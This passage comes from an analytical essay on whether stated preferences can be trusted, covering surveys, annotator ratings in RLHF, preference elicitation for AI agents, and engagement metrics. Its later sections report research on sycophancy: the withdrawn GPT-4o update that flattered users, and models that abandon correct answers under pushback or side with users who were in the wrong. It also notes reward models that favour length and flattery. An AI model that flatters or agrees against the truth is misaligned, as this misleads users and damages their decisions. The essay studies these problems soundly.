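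The relationship was also close to a straight line, as each step down the scale went with a roughly similar increase in the chance of leaving. Bond and Lang object that the steps on a happiness scale may be of very different sizes. If moving from 8 to 7 meant a tiny loss of satisfaction and moving from 4 to 3 an enormous one, the chance of quitting should jump at the lower end, assuming that quitting responds evenly to how people feel. Under that assumption, the nearly straight line makes the most extreme differences in step size less believable.

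Some people may have decided to leave and then rated their jobs lower, so the ratings did not necessarily cause them to leave. The comparison also concerns satisfaction with particular parts of life, so it is weaker evidence about answers to broad questions, where people differ in which period, and even whose life, they have in mind.

### Reading a weak link

A strong effect can look weak when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 10% of a company's staff say they are dissatisfied, and 25% of them quit within a year, compared with 8% of everyone else. The correlation between the answer and quitting is only 0.17, and about three quarters of those who quit had not said they were dissatisfied. But a manager could still use the survey to identify a group about three times as likely to leave as other staff.

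When the link between stated beliefs and behaviour is weak by any measure, the answers may be noisy or insincere, or people may hold the belief without acting on it. If the answers are noisy, the same people will give different answers when asked again, and the average of several answers will predict behaviour better than one. Insincere answers should change when people are paid for accuracy. If people sincerely hold a belief but don't act on it, their answers should stay the same when they are asked again or paid for accuracy, and the belief should predict behaviour better among people who can easily act on it, as it did among Vanguard's active traders.

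Partisans' spending responds little to elections, probably in part because they don't always believe what they say about the economy. But in Graham's reanalysis of earlier experiments, paying respondents removed only about a third of the gap between the parties on average. Random noise is not a good explanation either, because Mian and colleagues used county votes to predict the change in optimism, and careless answers by individuals largely cancel out in such a comparison.

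Many people hold beliefs about the national economy that they have little reason to act on when they buy groceries. The economy matters more when they choose investments, where some of the clearest partisan differences in behaviour have appeared. Cao and Wu cite a study by Meeuwis and colleagues (2022), which found that after Trump's 2016 victory Republicans moved their portfolios towards shares and Democrats towards safer assets. A home is also partly an investment, and few people would take out a mortgage just to show support for a president.

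## Human ratings used to train language models

Unlike pollsters and economists, companies that build language models use survey answers to train the models. They pay annotators to say which of two replies from a model is better, then adjust the model to write more replies of the preferred kind. An answer that doesn't reflect a real preference can therefore mislead the company about what people like and change what the model writes.

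### From comparisons to rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, to turn it into a helpful assistant. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and set out the usual steps. Developers may begin by showing the model examples of good replies. They then have it write several replies to the same prompt (whatever a user types), and annotators compare them. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the replies that people preferred. In the last step, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. People don't read most of these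 new replies, so mistakes in the reward model's scores affect the training uncorrected.

As Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of replies A and B, and the chance that an annotator picks A is the logistic function of r_A − r_B. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if 80% of annotators pick A, its lead is the natural logarithm of 80 ÷ 20, or 1.39, and a reward model trained on enough of their choices will learn a lead close to that.

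The 80% could arise because four people in five firmly prefer A and the fifth firmly prefers B, or because everyone slightly prefers A and picks it four times in five. A's lead is 1.39 in both cases. Converse and Achen disagreed about much the same ambiguity in political surveys.

### Annotators with no view

Suppose that 60% of annotators have a view about which of two replies, A or B, is better, and that 80% of those prefer A. The other 40% have no view but must pick one, so their answers are what Converse called non-attitudes. If they choose at random, A wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% of the comparisons, and the log-odds in its favor fall from 1.39 to 0.75. If they all pick B because it is longer, A wins only 48%, and the log-odds fall to −0.08. The reward model then learns to score B higher, although 80% of the annotators with a view prefer A.

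Collecting more comparisons cures neither problem. As in any survey, a larger sample only makes the wrong figure look more certain.

Training also magnifies these differences. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. If the model wrote A and B equally often at first and training runs to completion, the odds that it writes A instead of B become e^(lead ÷ β), where β is the weight of the penalty. The table uses β = 0.2.

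| What the 40% without a view do | A's share of choices | A's lead | Odds of A against B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the comparison | 80% | 1.39 | 1,024 to 1 |
| Toss a coin | 68% | 0.75 | 43 to 1 |
| Pick B because it is longer | 48% | −0.08 | 2 to 3 |

In the last row, annotators favour B by 52 to 48, and the model trained on their ratings writes B about 60% of the time.

The coin tossers have little effect in the table, where the model still almost always writes A, but they matter more when a reply is better in one way and worse in another. Suppose only 60% of annotators can judge accuracy, which reduces an accurate reply's lead from 1.39 to 0.75. Suppose also that everyone has a view about bullet points and 70% like them, which gives a reply with bullet points a lead of 0.85. A reward model that simply adds these leads should score an accurate reply without bullet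 points above an inaccurate reply with them, by 1.39 to 0.85. Because of the coin tossers, it scores the inaccurate reply higher, by 0.85 to 0.75. Random answers preserve the ranking of replies only when they are about equally common for every feature.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that researchers have worked hard on combining annotators' answers but have hardly asked whether those answers are preferences. They searched two public collections of ratings for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice.

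*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics and saw up to four replies to their opening message, each from a different model. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest, which offered two replies at a time.

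For the other collection, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They used a language model to write milder and more harmful versions of thousands of requests, and deliberately picked many borderline ones.

To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Prompts with similar wording and subject get similar embeddings. They paired prompts that the same person had rated if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs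 in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine and not limited to a few careless people.

They then took 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. For each case, they judged the kind of content, the quality of the reply and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it, and assigned the case to one of four categories.

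| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (the person seems to have misread the reply or the task) | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
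| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

The PluriHarms ratings came from only seven pairs of prompts, which nearly all of the 100 people had rated. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the pairs made equivalent requests in different words. On those three, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

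Some of this inconsistency cancels out across people. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so in that case the wording affected the group as a whole.

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistent ratings can change which prompts are judged harmful. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of the same annotator's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. They report that removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A company that trained a safety filter on the ratings could therefore make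 the filter stricter just by changing which annotators it kept.

### What counts as inconsistent

Many of the inconsistent pairs are ratings of two different replies to the same prompt. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical replies. In the other 70 the replies differed, and someone who rates a good reply 80 and a worse one 60 hasn't contradicted herself.

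This may also explain the gap between the overall rate of 20% and the median annotator's 56%. An appendix to the paper reports that 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent at the same similarity cut-off, so the median probably comes from this much larger set, though the gap could also arise if a few consistent people supplied most of the pairs. Opening messages with four replies each would produce up to 48,000 pairs of different replies to the same prompt. If the larger set consists mostly of such pairs, the 56% largely reflects people liking some replies better than others, which PRISM was designed to record.

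The PluriHarms figure has a similar fault. Two prompts with similar wording don't necessarily deserve the same rating, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. In at least 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the annotator had given a clearly higher score to the prompt they considered more harmful. Counting those cases as consistent lowers the inconsistency rate from 36% to 20%.

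The 44 identical PRISM cases are better evidence, but they can't show how common inconsistency is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. In some cases, the two ratings may not have been made at different times. After the opening message, participants rated two replies from the same model side by side, and short replies could easily be identical. Several of the published examples, such as a reply to a thank-you that received 100 and 50, come from the middle of a conversation. A person who sees the same reply twice may rate one copy and barely move the slider for the other.

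The four categories depend on interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and present the link between content and category as support for their scheme. But they used the content to decide the category, so the link was almost certain to appear. For PluriHarms, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others could disagree. For example, one of the two questions about the app asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps.

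The measure behind the 18.6% has a different weakness. Li and colleagues designed the prompts to vary in harmfulness, so the measure may partly separate people who draw fine distinctions from people who condemn a whole subject. Suppose a woman rates five prompts about self-harm at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, because they range from a nurse's question to a request for a method. If her ratings vary about as much across all 150 prompts, she scores as no more consistent than chance, even if she would give the same five ratings tomorrow. A man who rates all five at 90 looks perfectly consistent, and also much stricter.

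The headline percentage is hard to reconstruct. In their simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them. Some flips will also be due to chance. If 55 people in 100 rate a prompt above 50, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict about 41% of the time. A fair comparison would therefore show how many verdicts change when a random half of the annotators is removed.

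Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they accept that nobody knows whether filtering would improve one. They also studied scores, while developers mostly train on comparisons between replies. An annotator who scores every reply 20 points higher in the afternoon than in the morning is inconsistent by the 15-point rule but still ranks the replies in the same order.

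### Agreeing with oneself and with others

A more direct test is to give annotators the same comparison again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which people compared two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one of which used personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% is at least 11 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Still, 68% is close to the 65% that Converse found for political questions asked two years apart.

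The 74% figure also limits how accurately any reward model can predict choices. If people have stable preferences and report them with random error, as Achen assumed, then someone who agrees with herself 74% of the time reports her true preference about 85% of the time. A perfect model of her preferences would therefore predict only about 85% of her choices. The researchers' model predicted 73% of the strong preferences.

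People can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of replies on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again much later with the replies in reverse order, no one's rating moved by more than one point. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The annotators were rating similarity rather than preference, but the result shows why disagreement between annotators is poor evidence that they are answering at random.

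Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, studied why people disagree about a widely used set of comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. In samples where their own annotators disagreed, they attributed 37% of the problems to people setting different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to people using different criteria and 28% to the subject being a matter of taste. They also found plain mistakes. In one case, a user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other suggestions, and the original annotator preferred a reply about more board games to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

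Differences in criteria resemble the problem that Benjamin and colleagues found with happiness questions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean kind, and both may answer honestly and consistently. Repeating the question can't reveal the difference, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. The wording of instructions also matters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72 on a similar scale, although the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same.

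Annotators' beliefs about the system can also change their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. An annotator who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and one who thinks it makes mistakes will prefer the inland road, even if the two have identical values. In the paper's experiment, changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

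Li and colleagues go further and treat disagreement as information that developers should keep. In their data, people who had experienced more online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful, and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. Predictions tailored to each person were also more accurate than predictions that were the same for everyone, which would not happen if people's ratings differed only by chance. However, a person who habitually uses high numbers is also predictable, whatever her values. Annotators' personal characteristics explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues included the combined effects of those characteristics. Most of the variation came from the prompts, as expected, since they ranged from harmless to criminal. The rest could include both random error and individual values that no questionnaire captured.

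### Can a better model remove the noise?

Some researchers would accept that ratings are noisy and model the noise. This works well for annotators who choose at random. If a company knows that 40% of its annotators are guessing, it can subtract the 20 points they are expected to contribute to A's 68% and divide by 0.6 to recover the correct 80%. Repeated comparisons can help it estimate how many people are guessing.

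The same correction fails when the 40% pick the longer reply. Subtracting 20 points from 48% and dividing by 0.6 gives 47%, so B still appears better. The company would need to know that length was the cause and include it in the model. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly reply that guessing, misreading and weighing real considerations differently need separate treatment. This doesn't make better models useless, but someone has to find out what kind of error they should represent.

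Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many ratings are sound. Most people can tell a correct reply from nonsense, and would do so again a week later. Even in PluriHarms, 89% of people rated two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives within 15 points of each other. A company comparing a good model with a bad one may need little more than such ratings. Ratings matter most, and are least certain, when both replies are fluent and the difference between them is a matter of judgment or taste.

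### Longer and neater replies

Length is the best-known cue that annotators may follow. Lambert shows how ranking replies differs from rating them with two answers about the capital of France. One is just "Paris", and the other adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The annotator in his example prefers the second, and its length could have influenced her. She may value the extra facts, or she may feel that a longer answer shows more effort. In either case, a user who only wanted the name has more to read.

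Prasann Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that much of the improvement in reward during training came from longer replies. Training a model on a reward that measured only length reproduced most of the gains of ordinary RLHF. They measured those gains with preference judgments, so the result can mean either that users benefit from longer replies or that the judges share the reward model's bias toward them.

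The reward model can also exaggerate a preference that is weak or absent in people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues compared pairs of replies that differed in length, use of lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models and language models acting as judges favoured the embellished versions more than people did. A reward model learns from the features that distinguish preferred replies in its training data, and length is far easier to detect than accuracy. Annotators' errors are therefore only one source of the problem, and even honest ratings would not remove it.

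Developers can limit the effect by making replies the same length. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to keep replies to 50 words for this reason. But people's ratings of 50-word replies may not show what they want from a legal explanation or a recipe. Another approach is to add length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q_A − q_B + λ × (length_A − length_B))))

Here q is the quality of a reply apart from its length, and λ measures how strongly annotators favour length. The developer estimates both and then trains the language model on q alone. But longer replies are often more complete, and the developer can't tell from the annotators' choices how much of λ is bias and how much is the value of the additional information.

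### Repeats, ties and weights

The cheapest remedy is to show annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. Those 500 repeats would measure overall consistency to within about 4 percentage points. Repeats are less useful for judging individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues give a range for the minimum number per person, and even at the top of that range, 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. A company could easily dismiss a careful annotator who was unlucky.

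A "no preference" option is also simple to add, but many projects have gone without one. Kirk, Bean and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed gave annotators no way to say that neither reply was good. Yeh and colleagues found comparisons in Anthropic's data in which both replies gave harmful advice, such as how to cheat in exams. Without a "both are bad" option, the annotators had to choose arbitrarily. Lambert describes an early eight-point Anthropic scale that forced a choice because it had no midpoint, and a five-point scale that allows a tie.

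Annotators do use a tie option when they have one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgments (18%) were "about the same". If all the coin tossers in the earlier example chose the tie and the company excluded ties, A's lead would return to 1.39. The option helps less with annotators who follow length, because someone who thinks the longer reply is better has no reason to declare a tie. A tie also doesn't show whether an annotator has no view or has considered both replies and likes them equally.

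Other remedies give unreliable answers less influence. Developers can weight each answer's effect on the reward model by how consistent the annotator is, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose, or drop weak preferences altogether. After its retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only comparisons in which someone had called one reply "much better", which left 291 of the 821 judgments. The model was tested on the same kind of clear preference, so its 73% accuracy doesn't show that discarding the rest helped. Such a filter also removes the close cases in which a developer most needs guidance.

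If the less consistent half of annotators in PluriHarms really are more permissive, filtering them out makes the ratings stricter as well as more stable. A company could mistake that change in values for an improvement in quality. To tell the difference, it would need to check the ratings against something else, such as expert assessments of what each reply could help someone do. Where no such check exists, methods such as Prelec's truth serum could reward honest answers, but they can't help when an annotator has no preference to report.

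### What developers still need ratings for

Human ratings are now only one of several training signals. In mathematics and programming, a developer can reward a model for a correct answer or for code that passes a test, without asking anyone what they prefer. Developers can also build comparisons automatically. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without. A short program can confirm which reply followed the instruction, and the developer labels that one as preferred. He reports that on narrow tasks like this, such comparisons can work better than judgments of quality.

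Developers increasingly use language models to judge open-ended replies because they are cheap and consistent. In *TaP* (2025), different language models comparing the same replies agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, a higher rate than among human annotators. But agreement can also come from a shared bias, such as favouring long replies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared automated judgments with the choices of the users who had asked the questions. Ready-made reward models matched the users' clear preferences 59% of the time on average and a language model judge 60%, far below the 85% that the retest suggests is possible. Both also chose personalised replies more often than the users did.

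Automated judges don't fully replace human ratings. Developers may have trained the judge on human comparisons or written the principles it applies, so errors in human judgment, such as annotators' preference for flattering answers, can still pass to the new model.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of current training depends on ratings, because companies publish little about it. The instructions to annotators are normally private too. Lambert says a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and that much of the early work is thrown away while the company and its supplier settle what they want. According to Lambert, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with the tone of a reply or the quality of a poem. As developers move mathematics and code to automatic checks, more of the remaining ratings will concern questions on which annotators can most easily disagree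 or have no settled view.

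## What people say they want from AI systems and what they choose

Annotators rate replies that a model will write for other people, but an AI agent that carries out tasks for one person, such as booking travel, has to know what that person wants. She can describe it, or the agent can infer it from her past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover because she didn't think to rule that out.

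### Showing and telling

Ellis and Huang compared the two methods using lotteries, where the best choice depends on a person's attitude to risk. First, 267 American adults made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a sure sum or an 80% chance of a larger one. The participants then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents. Each person's bonus came from one lottery that either they or an agent had picked, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

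One copy of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 was given a person's earlier choices and predicted 74% of the new ones correctly. Another was given the person's instructions and predicted 71% correctly. A third, given no information about the person, still predicted 65% correctly because many people choose alike. The earlier choices improved accuracy by nine percentage points and the instructions by six. The three-point difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a choice in 13. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same earlier choices, did about as well as the first copy, at 75%.

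Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions if they were informative. Two difficult choices worked, as did two from a set designed to reveal departures from standard theory. With two easy choices, the agent reached only 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers the easy questions the same way.

Ellis and Huang then tested whether any written instructions would fall short, or only the ones people wrote. They gave Claude each person's 13 choices and had it write the instructions, under the same directions people had received. An agent that followed Claude's instructions was right 73% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from 74%. Written instructions can therefore convey nearly everything useful in the choices, but people's own instructions didn't. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and people's averaged 239, so some people may have been unwilling, rather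 than unable, to write more. When another model, GPT-5.4, wrote the instructions and made the predictions, it was right only 71% of the time.

The choice-based agent did better for 46% of people and the instruction-based agent for 28%, with the rest tied. Thirteen questions are too few to tell whether the people in that 28% should describe what they want instead. The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. Each question had two answers, so one agent was right whenever they disagreed, and the average gap implies that it was the choice-based agent about 57% of the time. If that percentage were the same for everyone and the disagreements fell at random, the choice-based agent would do better for about 49% of people and the instruction-based agent for about 29%, which is very similar to the real split.

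The evidence of a lasting difference is better for people whose choices depart from standard theory. Suppose someone chooses a sure sum over an 80% chance of a larger one, but chooses a 20% chance of the larger sum over a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under standard theory her preference should not change. Among people who showed no such reversals, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Among those who showed all four reversals the questions could detect, choices did better by about seven points. Ellis and Huang suggest that complicated preferences are harder to put into words.

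People were also poor at telling which method suited them. Before the second set of choices, each person picked one of the two agents to decide for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that proved more accurate, which is not clearly better than chance. If everyone had picked the choice-based agent, 62% would have been right. Most people picked the agent they expected to be more accurate, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two. Luck decided many of the individual results, so some of the wrong picks were reasonable.

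A real agent will often have both a person's instructions and information about their choices. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think the difference reflects how the two companies train their models. A user who gives both agents the same information could therefore get different decisions without knowing why.

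The experiment used people's later choices as its benchmark, which limits what it can show. If a man writes "don't let me gamble on long shots" and then gambles on several, the researchers would count his instructions as a poor guide to his preferences, although he may have meant them.

### When behaviour misleads

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she is hoping he will take it away. Kleinberg and his colleagues argue that online platforms make the host's mistake when they treat engagement, such as clicks and time spent, as a sign of what users want. Even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could make them worse off this way.

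Their model divides a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each post or video, and with probability p it moves straight on to the next one. Only when it doesn't react can the reflective self decide whether to leave. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Every item also costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The reflective self's expected gain from a visit is

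gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and the expected number of items viewed is

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when the reflective self is interested, and the second covers the time when it wants to leave but the impulsive self keeps going. The table shows some cases with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Gain to the reflective self |
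|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the number of items viewed can't tell the second row from the third. In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off, so her reflective self decides not to visit. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop watching, engagement will rise steadily until the user suddenly quits. The content that is hardest to put down may also be the best, so Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that gripping content is always bad.

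The model shows how engagement could mislead a platform, but not how often it does. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for evidence on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

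On average, users rated tweets chosen for engagement 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, but among political tweets they rated those chosen for engagement 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets chosen for engagement expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, and left readers feeling worse about their opponents. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. Time spent was therefore a misleading measure of what users said they wanted, mainly where politics was involved.

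The researchers built a third feed for each user by choosing the ten tweets that the user most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had collected. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one. It was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about equally common in both feeds. Following people's stated wishes could therefore show them less anger but also fewer opposing views.

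Nobody used this third feed, so the study can't show whether people would have been more satisfied with it after a month. Twitter could choose from far more than 20 tweets, and might have found civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

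### An assistant that agrees too much

A user who shows an AI assistant a weak business plan may enjoy praise and rate the reply highly, then lose her savings on it. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) reported that assistants would drop correct answers when users challenged them, and that human ratings can favour replies that agree with the user.

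In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

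User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. The update did well in the company's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy directly, and the company released the update because users had reacted well. It finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. In an announcement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its user forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

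OpenAI describes this explanation of its own mistake as preliminary. The update combined several changes, including new data and changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The explanation is better evidence about the decision to release the update, in which the company trusted users' immediate reactions over its testers' doubts.

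Experiments can compare how people react to an AI system with how it affects their judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

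People who talked to the endorsing assistant felt more strongly that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated the replies about half a point higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. In a related experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a human had written the replies and others that an AI system had. People thought less of replies they believed came from an AI system, but the endorsement influenced them just as much.

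In the conversations about real conflicts, no one knew who had been in the wrong, so feeling more certain was not necessarily a mistake. Two experiments avoided this problem by using imaginary conflicts that other people had already judged, and the effects were larger. None of the experiments had a neutral assistant, so the difference could come from endorsement making people surer of themselves, disapproval making them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

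*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an assistant that presents several perspectives without taking sides. Two of its studies also include one that questions the user's views. Its main conclusion, reflected in the title, is that the harm from sycophancy grows over time and extends to people's interactions with each other.

An assistant can also mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that the numbers had to be even. If someone guessed multiples of four and the assistant offered 8, 12 and 16, every example would fit the rule but strengthen the wrong guess. A random example such as 10 would show that the guess was wrong. Of the people who received random examples, 29.5% found the rule,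 compared with 5.9% of those who used a chatbot with no special instructions. That chatbot's effect was indistinguishable from that of one told to confirm people's guesses.

### Accurate but less popular

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value when saying what they want from AI. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of one language model. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were told to agree with the user, either mildly or strongly. A simulated user repeatedly challenged each version with wrong answers to factual questions. Separately, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

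| Version | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Average rating for respect |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.66 |
| Told to agree strongly | 8.7% | 4.47 |

The ordinary version kept 59.6% of its answers correct. People rated it higher than the accuracy-first version for satisfaction (4.41 against 3.76) and trust (4.26 against 3.73). Telling the model to flatter people more did not raise its ratings further. Naveed and Fain point out that the ordinary version already agreed with users a great deal, so there may have been little approval left to gain.

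The experiment doesn't show that people who claim to want the truth prefer to hear falsehoods. The factual questions came from a separate test, so the people who gave the ratings never chose between a true answer and a false one. They were discussing matters of opinion, and may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its disagreement with them. People can also sincerely want truthfulness when they don't have to give anything up for it, and still want other things more.

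The ratings were also a poor guide to how much people gained from the conversations. Between 36% and 39% of discussions ended in a change of opinion, whichever version people had talked to. People lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, which could be a benefit or a harm, since the topics had no right answer. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with the assistant's advice. Those advised by the accuracy-first version added the most words, but an automated grader found no clear difference in the quality of the final emails. Improvements were small for everyone, about 0.3 points on a scale of 0 to 5, so the emails may have been too short and easy for better advice to make a difference.

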